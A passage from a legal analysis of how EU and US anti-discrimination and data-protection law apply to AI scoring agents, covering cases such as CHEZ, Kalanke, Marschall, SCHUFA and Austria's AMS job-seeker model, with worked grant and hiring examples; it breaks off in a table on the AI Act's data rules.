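The simplest case is a variable that corresponds exactly to a protected attribute. In the British case *James v. Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pensionable age swim free. Peter James and his wife were both 61, but the pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so she got in free and he paid 75 pence. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had directly discriminated by sex. The court in *Dekker* likewise held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination.

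Most proxies track a protected group less closely than this, and for those the Court of Justice looks at why someone adopted the rule. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it was preventing tampering and theft. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter.

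The Court of Justice held that Nikolova could rely on the race directive because she suffered from a measure aimed at the ethnic group around her. The policy would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. The Court left that question to the national court but pointed to several signs of such reasons. The company used high meters only in Roma districts, it had said that mostly Roma people tampered with meters, and for about 25 years it had treated every resident as a suspect without checking who had tampered.

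The Danish housing case follows the same approach. Danish law requires local plans to reduce the number of public family homes in certain poor areas if more than half the residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". Some tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen faced losing their homes. Areas with similar unemployment, crime, education and income were exempt if they were below the 50% threshold. "Western" countries include Australia, the United States and the whole EU.

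Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta thought this was direct discrimination, and according to EU Law Analysis (2026), the Court adopted much of her reasoning but did not go quite so far. Under the ruling reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025), the law discriminates directly if it is based on the ethnic origin of most residents and treats everyone in those areas worse than people in comparable areas. The Danish court must decide whether it does, and may consult the law's preparatory documents. If it does not, the law could still be indirect discrimination, and Denmark would have to show that its aim of social cohesion justifies the threat to people's homes.

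The grant example shows how much this differs from comparing success rates. Suppose the agent subtracts five points from the score of everyone in one district, where most residents belong to an ethnic group B, because the city assumes that such people exaggerate. Two of the eight applicants near the cutoff live there.

| Group | Plain score | Lives in the district? | New score | Grant before | Grant after |
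|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | no | 75 | yes | yes |
| B | 74 | yes | 69 | yes | no |
| A | 73 | yes | 68 | yes | no |
| A | 72 | no | 72 | yes | yes |
| B | 71 | no | 71 | no | yes |
| A | 70 | no | 70 | no | yes |
| B | 69 | no | 69 | no | no |
| B | 66 | no | 66 | no | no |

If nobody else crosses the cutoff, group A still gets 60 grants and group B still gets 40, so an audit that only counted grants by group would find no change. But under *CHEZ*, both applicants who lost out could claim direct discrimination, including the one in group A. If the city had instead chosen the district because checks there had uncovered many false claims, regardless of who lived there, the deduction would more likely be treated as indirect discrimination. The city would then have to explain why it could not verify each applicant's figures instead.

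### Does a learned preference count?

In both cases, someone had written the rule, but an agent might learn the same deduction from old files without anyone at the city knowing. In *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) looks mainly to indirect discrimination law for protection against such systems. He admits that this protection is weak because a rejected borrower can't see whether the lender rejects a disproportionate number of women, and because the standard for justifying a disparity is vague.

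In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that lawyers have underestimated direct discrimination because they borrowed the American assumption that it requires intent. They argue that an algorithm can discriminate directly if it relies on an exact proxy for a protected attribute, which it might assemble from several variables, or if it reproduces the prejudice of the people whose decisions it learned from. Sargeant and Magnusson apply the argument to British law and add that courts there ask whether the person would have received the same treatment but for the protected attribute.

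The argument is strongest when a paired test reveals the preference. If changing only the signs of an applicant's ethnic origin lowers the score by five points, ethnic origin is the reason for the lower score in the only sense that applies to software, and nobody has to explain what the operator was thinking. The Danish ruling suggests that applicants need not prove they lost a particular grant, since the Court treated an increased risk of losing one's home as less favourable treatment.

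The argument is harder to extend to the learned district deduction, because a postcode is not an exact proxy and the test in *CHEZ* depends on the reasons for a measure. If earlier caseworkers marked the district down because they distrusted group B, that distrust may also be the reason for the model's deduction, but proving this would mean reconstructing why they decided old files as they did. Many such cases will probably remain indirect discrimination. If the city discovers the deduction and keeps it while believing that group B exaggerates, however, that belief supplies the missing reason, because *CHEZ* also covers reasons for maintaining a measure.

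EU rules on proof help claimants a little, because once they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice applied this idea to a Danish employer's pay system. Because employees could not tell how their pay was set, statistics showing that women earned less on average were enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose scores nobody can explain, though claimants still need the statistics. In Finland, it took an ombudsman with powers of investigation to find out which factors the credit score used.

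### What US law lets a credit score use

Unlike the new EU rule on consumer credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also protects business borrowers against discrimination by religion, marital status and age. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, makes a statistical exception only for age. A scoring system may use age if its developer built the system from data on both creditworthy and non-creditworthy past applicants, validated it by accepted statistical methods, and keeps revalidating it.

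Even then, a lender may not give applicants aged 62 or over fewer points for age than the most favoured younger group. If its model gives 10 points to people in their fifties and 4 to people in their twenties, it must give a 70-year-old at least 10, but this rule does not stop it from giving people in their twenties only 4.

A system that doesn't meet the statistical standard is "judgmental", and may consider age only to assess something relevant to the loan, such as whether the borrower will retire before the loan ends. An AI agent that scores an applicant's file will usually be judgmental, unless the lender has validated it on real borrowers. A preference for applicants in their fifties could therefore become unlawful when a lender replaces a conventional statistical model with such an agent.

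Until 21 July 2026, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. The test came from congressional reports of the 1970s, one of which said courts should use *Griggs* as a guide. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that removed the test, argues that the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact only in statutes whose wording refers to effects, and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such wording. A lender may now use neutral criteria unless it designs or applies them as proxies intended to help or harm a protected group.

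The table applies three sets of rules to Svea Ekonomi's variables.

| Variable | Finnish tribunal | EU directives since November 2026 | Regulation B since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | unlawful | unlawful | unlawful |
| First language | unlawful | unlawful if it is direct ethnic discrimination; otherwise lawful only if justified | allowed unless an intentional proxy |
| Place of residence | unlawful | same as for language | allowed unless an intentional proxy |
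| Age | unlawful as used | lawful only if objective criteria justify it | allowed in a validated scoring system, with protection from 62 |

The last column describes the regulation, but courts may read the statute differently. The plaintiffs in National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) argue that the new rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. It says the Supreme Court may well side with the agency. The statute's text favours the agency, but Congress did not change the effects test for decades while it amended other parts of the Act. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

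### Lending programmes for particular groups

American credit law also makes an exception for special-purpose credit programmes. Under the Act, a lender may set one up for people whom its ordinary standards leave out, and refuse everyone else. Before July 2026, a bank had to write a plan and identify a class of people who would probably be denied credit or get it on worse terms. It could then restrict the programme to, say, women or Black business owners.

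The new rule prohibits commercial lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. The prohibition doesn't cover programmes run by non-profit organisations or authorised by federal or state law. But Section 1981 still applies despite the Act's exception, so a charity that restricted loans by race could face the same objection as the Fearless Fund.

Banks may still build a programme around age, religion or marital status, but they now need evidence that, without the programme, that characteristic would have kept each participant from getting the credit. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) concludes that the rule practically eliminates commercial programmes for underserved groups. The evidence requirement alone would deter most banks, because a bank lending to a widow under a programme for unmarried people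 would have to document that it would otherwise have refused her because of her marital status. That is close to a written admission that its ordinary lending breaks the law.

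## German hiring preferences for women and the limits of positive action

EU law also permits some preferences for disadvantaged groups, under an exception for positive action. The Court of Justice set the limits of this exception mainly in three German cases and one Swedish case, all about preferences for women in public-sector jobs.

### An automatic preference in Bremen

Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glissmann worked for Bremen's parks department, and both wanted to manage the same section. Kalanke had joined in 1973, two years before Glissmann, and was already the section manager's permanent assistant. Management and an arbitrator favoured Kalanke, but a conciliation board judged the two equally qualified. The post therefore had to go to Glissmann under a 1990 Bremen law that gave women priority over equally qualified men wherever women made up less than half the staff in a pay bracket.

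In *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995), the Court held that Bremen's preference for women was unlawful sex discrimination. A 1976 directive allowed measures to promote equal opportunity, but the Court read that exception strictly and held that it did not cover "absolute and unconditional priority" for women. The directive only let Bremen equalise people's chances of reaching each grade, whereas Bremen was trying to produce equal numbers of women and men in every grade directly.

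The German labour court had considered the law mild because it took sex into account only when candidates were equally qualified. But Kalanke disputed that he and his colleague were equally qualified. If the board had misjudged the candidates, he lost to a less qualified colleague because of his sex.

Women's rights advocates said they would fight to amend the EU treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *European Court Rejects Using Quotas to Hire and Promote Women*. Since May 1999 the treaty has expressly allowed "specific advantages" at work for the under-represented sex.

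### Room for exceptions

Hellmut Marschall, a teacher in North Rhine-Westphalia, applied for a higher-grade post at a school in Schwerte. The authorities rated him and a female candidate equally and planned to promote her, because fewer women than men held posts in that grade. The state's law resembled Bremen's but contained a saving clause, under which the woman would not get priority if "reasons specific to an individual [male] candidate tilt the balance in his favour".

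The Court accepted this kind of rule in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997). It reasoned that equal qualifications don't give men and women equal chances, because employers may assume that women will interrupt their careers or be less flexible about their working hours. A rule may prefer women to offset such prejudice if it guarantees every equally qualified man an objective assessment that can override the preference.

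The reasons in the man's favour must not discriminate against women. The state pointed out that employers had traditionally promoted men for their seniority or for being the family's sole breadwinner. An official who accepted those reasons as exceptions would bring back the bias that the preference was meant to offset.

France and the United Kingdom objected, probably correctly, that the clause would apply only rarely, so most cases would end as they did in Bremen. The Court left the German court to examine how the state had applied the clause.

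### Targets in Hesse and a chair in Gothenburg

In *Georg Badeck and Others* (2000), 46 members of Hesse's parliament challenged a more elaborate law. Departments had to set binding two-year targets for appointing and promoting women, adapted to each sector. They assessed qualifications first, counting experience from raising children or caring for relatives if it was relevant to the job. Between equals, the woman won if the department needed her to meet its target and no reason of "greater legal weight" favoured the man. Hesse listed five groups whose claims could outweigh the preference:

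- former public employees who had left to care for their families
- part-timers who had cut their hours for the same reason and wanted full-time work
- former soldiers who had volunteered for at least 12 years
- seriously disabled people
- the long-term unemployed.

The Court found no automatic priority in this system. It also let Hesse reserve half its training places for women in occupations where they were under-represented, because men could still train in the private sector. And it accepted a rule that departments invite either all qualified women or at least as many women as men to interview. Because an interview improves someone's chances without deciding who gets the job, an agent that screens applicants has more room to favour women than one that makes the final choice.

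The Swedish case, *Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000), began when the University of Gothenburg advertised a chair in hydrospheric science under a national scheme to increase the number of female professors. Judging science alone, the selection board gave Leif Anderson five votes and a candidate named Destouni three. When it took the scheme into account, she beat him six votes to two. After she withdrew, the university's rector appointed the next woman, Elisabet Fogelqvist, although most of the board considered Anderson much better.

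Under the scheme, a sufficiently qualified woman took priority over a better-qualified man unless the gap in their qualifications was so great that appointing her would breach "objectivity". The Court struck this down because nobody could say precisely where that limit lay, so the choice ultimately depended on sex. The scheme was disproportionate, even when limited to a fixed number of posts, so the new treaty provision did not justify it. But the Court allowed a preference between candidates of "equivalent or substantially equivalent merits", as long as each received an objective assessment.

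### Permission without a duty

The provisions now in force use similar wording for different attributes and fields.

| Provision | Attribute | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, Article 157(4) | Sex | Work |
| Directive 2006/54, Article 3 | Sex | Work |
| Directive 2000/78, Article 7 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work |
| Directive 2000/43, Article 5 | Race or ethnic origin | Work, housing, services and more |
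| Directive 2004/113, Article 6 | Sex | Goods and services |

These provisions let member states adopt positive action but do not require it. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) notes that some countries extend it to private employers and others don't, so a company has to check national law before it instructs its agents to apply positive action. Employers must, however, make reasonable accommodation for disabled workers. A 2022 directive also sets listed companies a target of 40% of non-executive directors, or 33% of all directors, from the under-represented sex. Companies that miss the target must generally choose a candidate of that sex over an equally qualified candidate of the other, with an exception much like the one in *Marschall*.

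### The test as a procedure for an agent

The table turns the Court's conditions into checks for an employer that wants its agent to help apply a preference for women.

| Condition | Check | If the condition is not met |
|---|---|---|
| National law allows the preference | The employer confirms this before using the agent | Ignore sex |
| Women are under-represented | The employer counts women and men in the grade | Ignore sex |
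| The candidates' merits are equal or nearly equal | The agent scores everyone without using sex, then applies a margin fixed in advance | The higher score wins |
| Each candidate gets an objective assessment | A reviewer looks for published reasons that could outweigh the preference | Do not apply the preference |
| The preference is proportionate | The employer checks that its target still requires the preference | Ignore sex |

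Suppose a European city uses the agent to fill 100 jobs in a grade where women are under-represented, and national law allows a preference for them. The scores are the same as for the grants, with men in group A and women in group B. On scores alone, the last job would go to a man who scored 72, and a woman who scored 71 would just miss it. The city has decided in advance to treat gaps of up to two points as ties.

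The agent sends both files to a personnel officer, who checks them against a published list like Hesse's. The man has been unemployed for three years, which is a listed reason to prefer him, so he gets the job. If no listed reason had applied to him, and nothing else specific to him had decided the matter in his favour, the woman would have got it. This numerical tie-breaker should pass the test.

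Suppose the city saves time by telling the agent to choose the woman whenever the gap is two points or less. She gets the job, and nobody considers the man's unemployment. This is the automatic preference that *Kalanke* forbids. The two procedures would often choose the same people, so the city would need records of the individual assessments to show which one it had used.

An automatic tie-breaker with a two-point margin ranks a woman above any man who leads her by up to two points. Apart from exact ties, this has the same effect as giving every woman a two-point bonus. With a five-point margin, the women on 71 and 69 would displace the men on 73 and 72, as they did with the five-point bonus. The margin therefore needs its own justification.

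### How close is equal?

The Court has never defined "substantially equivalent" numerically. Weerts and colleagues ask whether hiring a woman with a model score of 0.90 over a man with 0.92 would count as positive action. As an illustration, they suggest treating scores within 0.05 of each other as equal, or five points on the grant agent's scale. They also warn that exact scores hide the uncertainty in a model's predictions.

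The city can measure part of that uncertainty by having the agent score the same files many times. If each file's score has a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two files has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points (the square root of two). A one-point lead is then weak evidence of a real difference between the files. A four-point lead is nearly three standard deviations and probably does reflect a real difference, so a five-point margin would be too wide for this agent.

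Consistent scores can still predict job performance badly. If the city widened its margin to allow for that too, employers with the least accurate agents would have the most freedom to choose by sex. An agent that can't separate half the shortlist isn't good enough to rank it, and the city should collect better evidence about the candidates before it considers anyone's sex.

Merit is also hard to reduce to a score. In the Gothenburg case, Fogelqvist had a slight advantage in administration, but the Swedish appeals board gave more weight to science. Weerts and colleagues observe that women are often steered into tasks that count for less in such assessments. In *Badeck*, the Court let employers reconsider which experience counts, for men and women alike. An employer can likewise reconsider its agent's scoring criteria, and may then need the preference less often.

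### Can software make the individual assessment?

None of the four rulings requires a human assessor, but the Court decided them before software could read a job application. A fixed formula could not meet the requirement in *Marschall*, because it considers only the facts its designer chose. An agent can read the whole file and notice that a candidate left work to care for a parent. It is less able to judge a reason that nobody anticipated, and North Rhine-Westphalia worded its clause loosely so that officials could consider such reasons. Weerts and colleagues expect courts to strike down automatic preferences and to require human oversight that works in practice.

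Adding a human reviewer may not be enough. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which examines how people use uncertain predictions under British law, cites research in which most human overrides of a model were no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. People also tend to accept a model's recommendation even when it is wrong. If an officer approves the woman in all 200 ties, the officer may have found no good reason to do otherwise or may not have read the files.

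To test whether the saving clause has any effect, the city could take old files, add one of the listed reasons to the man's, and see whether the result changes. If it never does, the clause has no effect in practice. The same test can show whether the agent or the officer gives men credit for being breadwinners, which *Marschall* rules out. Sargeant and colleagues would also require reviewers to record why they agreed or disagreed with the model, which is probably the best protection against rubber-stamping. Those records would help a court see how the city had applied its rule.

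The most defensible arrangement is for the agent to search both files for relevant facts and for a trained person to decide how much weight to give those facts. The extra work is modest because only candidates near the cut-off need this review.

### Corrections that are not positive action

Some researchers describe technical methods for making models fairer as positive action. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) applies the term to its own method, which considers what a model would predict for certain women if their capital gains were higher. Calling a fairness method positive action can create legal problems, because many such methods would fail the Court's test.

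Demographic parity, a common method, gives every group the same selection rate. In the job example, that means selecting 50 men and 50 women and, as with race norming, using separate cut-offs, here at least 11 points apart. Candidates whose scores differ that much do not count as nearly equal, and the agent would apply the cut-offs without assessing anyone individually. Training the model to meet the same goal keeps the quota but makes it harder to see.

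Weerts and colleagues argue that many other corrections need no such justification, because they prevent discrimination instead of favouring anyone. Suppose recruiters used to rate women as less ambitious than equally ambitious men, and a model learned from those ratings. Correcting the ratings removes an unfair advantage for men and stops the model from repeating the recruiters' discrimination. Kim makes a similar argument about American law. Both arguments apply to the correction to the grant model that counted debts to relatives for everyone.

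The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took this approach in 2023. The dating app Breeze had asked whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act.

The argument depends on evidence that the measurement is wrong. If women score lower on average, the scores alone can't show whether the agent underrates them or they have had less access to training. Equalising selection rates treats the whole gap as an error, so it may overcorrect and become positive action. Replacing the faulty measure is better. For example, a hospital that uses past spending to estimate medical need could count patients' chronic conditions instead.

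Weerts and colleagues go further and question whether the line between preventing discrimination and positive action is meaningful, because past inequality shaped the society that courts treat as neutral. This argument is less convincing as a guide to the law. If correcting any effect of past inequality counted as preventing discrimination, the Swedish scheme could have qualified too, but the Court rejected it. Their practical proposal, which resembles Colorado's repealed duty of care, does not depend on this argument. It would require organisations to justify what a model predicts, how they deal with differences in its accuracy between groups, and how they act on its predictions.

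### Race, services and grants

The directives allow positive action for all the attributes they protect, but the Court's case law on it has mostly concerned sex, usually at work. The Breeze opinion concerned ethnic origin and a service, but a national equality body issued it and treated the correction as something other than positive action. In the Danish housing case, according to Courthouse News, the Court insisted on concrete evidence that the measures were necessary and that nothing less disruptive would work. That case did not involve a preference for a minority, but a city that favoured an ethnic minority should expect similar demands.

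The job cases are also hard to apply to the grant agent. For grants, merit means need, so choosing an applicant with a lower score means passing over someone who needs the grant more. It is also unclear what counts as under-representation. If women win 40 of the 100 grants, the agent may be scoring them too low, or fewer women than men may be poor. The city would be safer encouraging women to apply, since the Court has been more lenient about outreach than about quotas.

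An American employer has less freedom than a European one to favour women openly. *Johnson* still permits a choice much like the one between 72 and 71, and *Weber* allowed half of training places to be reserved for Black workers, as Hesse did for women, but both precedents are vulnerable. The American ban on adjusting test scores has no counterpart in the EU directives, and inviting at least as many women as men to interview, as Hesse did, would probably violate Title VII. The two systems differ most on race, where an American city must satisfy strict scrutiny, while the EU's race directive expressly permits positive action. A fixed five-point bonus for women in hiring would almost certainly be unlawful in both systems.

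## Austria's job-seeker model and the rules on automated decisions

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, openly gave women lower scores in a model that predicted how likely unemployed people were to find work. A lower score could get a woman more or less help, because the AMS planned to spend the most on people with middling chances. Austria's data protection authority banned the model in 2020. The lawsuits that followed were about automated decisions, so no court decided whether the model's weights were discriminatory.

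### Weights for sex, age and care duties

Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018) explain in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* that they used logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each of a person's characteristics and converts the total into a probability. If the total is z, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−z).

The calculation starts from 0.10, the value for a man under 30 who is an Austrian citizen, has only compulsory schooling and works in services. He is healthy, has worked steadily for four years and lives in a region with plenty of jobs. The formula gives him a 52% chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months. The table shows what his chance would be if he differed only in the listed characteristics.

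| Difference | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52% |
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.29 (−0.14 and −0.15) | 45% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Health impairment that limits work | −0.67 | 36% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 56% |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 | 51% |

The model counted care duties only for women. Some of the largest weights were unrelated to protected attributes. A patchy work record subtracted 0.74, while having registered as unemployed in at least three of the past four years added 1.98, perhaps because seasonal workers lose and regain jobs every year.

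The published equation is only an example. The AMS had separate versions for people with incomplete records, such as recent immigrants and young people. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025), the equation is also only a representation of the working system, which grouped people by their combination of characteristics.

### A father and a mother

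The model divided job-seekers into three groups. Anyone with a short-term chance of employment above 66% went into the high group. Anyone with less than a 25% chance of 180 days' work in two years went into the low group, and everyone else went into the middle group.

The high group was to get quick job placement and few other measures, while the middle group was to get the full range of support. Accounts of the low group differ. Achterhold and colleagues write that the AMS would send people in this group to outside providers and give them no support measures of its own. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group could use 90% to 95% of the measures but not expensive specialist training. The second account draws on the court case and is probably closer to what the AMS finally planned.

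Suppose a father and a mother are both 35 and share childcare equally. Both are healthy Austrians in the same favourable region, with an apprenticeship, a service job, a steady work record and one short spell of unemployment. The father's total is 0.10 − 0.13 + 0.28 + 0.65 = 0.90, with 0.28 for the apprenticeship and 0.65 for the earlier unemployment. This gives him a 71% chance. The mother loses 0.14 for her sex and 0.15 for care duties, which leaves 0.61, or 65%. He goes into the high group and she into the middle one, so the negative weights bring her more support.

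The weights could also reduce the support a mother gets. The long-term prediction uses its own weights, but suppose that being a woman with care duties lowers the total by the same 0.29. If a father with a poor work record has a 26% chance, an otherwise identical mother has 21%. He stays in the middle group, but she drops into the low one and loses access to the expensive training.

### Did the model describe the labour market?

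The AMS defended the weights as a description of the labour market, in which women with children do find work less easily. This reasonably answers the charge that its statisticians were prejudiced, but it doesn't justify treating the two parents differently, because EU law doesn't accept an accurate average as a defence to direct sex discrimination. Spending most on the middle group was a policy choice that didn't follow from the data, and it determined whether a low score helped or hurt a job-seeker.

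When Achterhold and colleagues tested the model on records of young job-seekers in Vienna, it misclassified more than 30% of them. It also tended to put women in the high group by mistake, even though their sex lowered their scores. This error is worse for job-seekers because someone who needs help doesn't get it, whereas the opposite error mainly costs the service money.

Deleting the weight for sex would have raised women's scores and could have put even more of them in the high group. Most of the technical corrections the researchers tried made the model fairer with only a modest loss of accuracy. The results come from young people in one city, so they don't show how the model would have scored a 55-year-old in the countryside.

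*Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis 2025), a report for the Council of Europe, cites earlier research as showing that the model discriminated against single mothers and job-seekers with a migration background, among others. The claim is strongest for people near the 25% threshold. Near the 66% threshold, a father with care duties has the better complaint, because the model ignored those duties and so he got less support. "Migration background" is also too broad a label for the published weights, which favoured citizens of other EU countries over Austrians.

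### The 2020 ban

The AMS ran a pilot from late 2018 and planned to make advisers use the model from January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited the planned use unless the AMS found a suitable legal basis. It argued that the law did not clearly allow the AMS to create new information about people by profiling them, and that the model broke Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. Although the article is worded as a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, it works as a ban that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

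The ban has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same protections and require measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination.

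The AMS replied that its advisers made the final decision. A 2019 leaflet from the labour ministry (BMASGK), *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem*, also described the model as proposing a group. The authority feared that advisers with little time per client would routinely accept the proposal, and noted that only internal guidelines prohibited this. In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention, and that possible misuse by advisers was a separate matter.

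### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

Three years later, the EU Court of Justice undermined that reasoning in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. But the German court had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

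The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the agency that calculated the score could have said that it decided nothing, and the bank that used the score could not have explained it without knowing how it was calculated.

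Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), applied this to the AMS. It rejected the authority's argument that the law had to name the model. The court held that a statute setting out the service's task and listing the data it may use was enough for ordinary processing. But Article 22 requires more, and the court saw no provision in the employment service statute that authorised automated decisions with the necessary safeguards.

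The case therefore depended on how much the score influenced advisers. Advisers had the final say, but that alone did not exempt the model from the rules on automated decisions, since the bank in the SCHUFA case had the final say too. The lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it, so it had to hear the case again.

### Why the AMS won in 2025

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban again. According to PPC Land, it found that advisers always interviewed people before assessing their chances, and that they were allowed, and sometimes required, to depart from the score. They could see why the model had chosen a group and ask a colleague to check it. The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction. Advisers were trained to consider things the model left out, including motivation, debts and housing. The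 AMS also monitored how often advisers changed the result, so it could step in if someone always accepted the score.

These safeguards are much stronger than a signature at the end of a process, but most of them describe what advisers were supposed to do. The court saw no sign that advisers would simply follow the score anyway. But the AMS never made the model compulsory, so there was little routine use in which such a sign could have appeared. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. The AMS could have tested for this by giving advisers the same file with different scores and counting how often they assigned a different final group.

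A case involving a credit agency ended differently the same month. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that an energy supplier had rejected a customer solely because of a score from the agency KSV1870. The data protection authority found that calculating and sending the score was a prohibited automated decision. The customer had no adviser to talk to, so this case is much closer to SCHUFA.

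The AMS won too late to save its model. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, leaving the data protection authority only an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). But the AMS had already had to delete the model's data in 2020, losing most of an investment of about €2.5 million. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression.

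### Who reads the 400 applications?

Suppose a European city's agent scores the 400 grant applications and an official reads only the eight files near the cutoff. The scores alone settle the other 392 cases, including 296 refusals. Article 22 would very probably cover those refusals, even if the official signs the whole list. Reviewing only close cases may be enough for a lawful tie-breaker in hiring, but the remaining results are still not human decisions.

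The city could have officials assess every file and give them the time and authority to disagree with the agent, but that would use up much of the time the agent saves. The city could instead rely on a law that authorises the automated decision, if one exists, or ask applicants for explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis here because it must be freely given, and someone who urgently needs the money can hardly refuse unless the city offers an equally good human assessment.

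The rule may become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR and other laws, as Austria's data protection authority reported in its newsletter (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The proposal, which is not yet law, would let an organisation use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would help lenders more than a city that gives money away.

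### The explanation a person can demand

People who face an automated decision under Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the secret against the customer's right to know.

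The Austrian mother could have learned a great deal from such an explanation. She would learn little from the equation alone, but she would understand at once that a father with the same record and the same children scores 71%. A paired test measures this difference between their scores. However, an organisation can choose which differences to explain and might tell her only that a longer work record would have helped, so she should ask specifically about sex and care duties.

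An agent makes this duty harder to meet. If nobody knows that it adds five points to group B's scores, the city can't tell a rejected group A applicant about the extra points, and the agent's own explanation may be false.

Austrian courts are still working out how much detail an explanation of an automated decision must give. In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that a credit agency had said too little about the logic of its automated credit decisions, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) set aside a later ruling by the same court in another credit-scoring dispute about the duty to explain.

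### Data that can reveal bias

Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing especially sensitive data, including data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and citizenship are not on the list. Health impairment was the only attribute in the Austrian model that Article 9 covered. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof accepted its use because getting people into work is a substantial public interest, the service recorded only health problems that limited the work someone could do, and the law prohibited it from passing this information on to employers.

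These limits protect people from misuse of their data but also make discrimination harder to find. Achterhold and colleagues knew each person's sex and whether that person later found work, so they could show that the model wrongly put women in the high group. They would have needed sensitive data to check for the same error by ethnic origin.

Article 9 also covers ethnicity guessed from names. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), a Lithuanian case about publishing the names of officials' partners, the Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation is sensitive. By the same reasoning, an agent that reads a letter about a church choir may be processing data on religion, even unintentionally. Article 22 is stricter still about automated decisions based on such data, allowing them only with explicit consent or under a law that serves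 a substantial public interest.

If an organisation asks people for consent to use their data in a bias test, those who distrust the authorities most are likely to refuse, and the test may then miss the people whom the system treats worst. Invented applications require no consent because they contain nobody's data. They can show whether changing a name changes a score, but not whether the agent predicts need equally well for real members of each group.

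### Article 10(5) and the omnibus

The AI Act of 2024 offered a way to resolve this conflict. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. Article 10(5) let developers use sensitive data for this, under the same limits on necessity, access and storage that Article 4a now sets. They also had to restrict reuse of the data, protect it with measures such as pseudonyms, keep it within the organisation and record why they needed it.

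The table compares the original Act with the version amended by the digital omnibus.

| | AI Act of 2024 | Since the 2026 omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use sensitive data to find and correct bias | Developers of high-risk systems | Developers and users of AI systems, high-risk or not |
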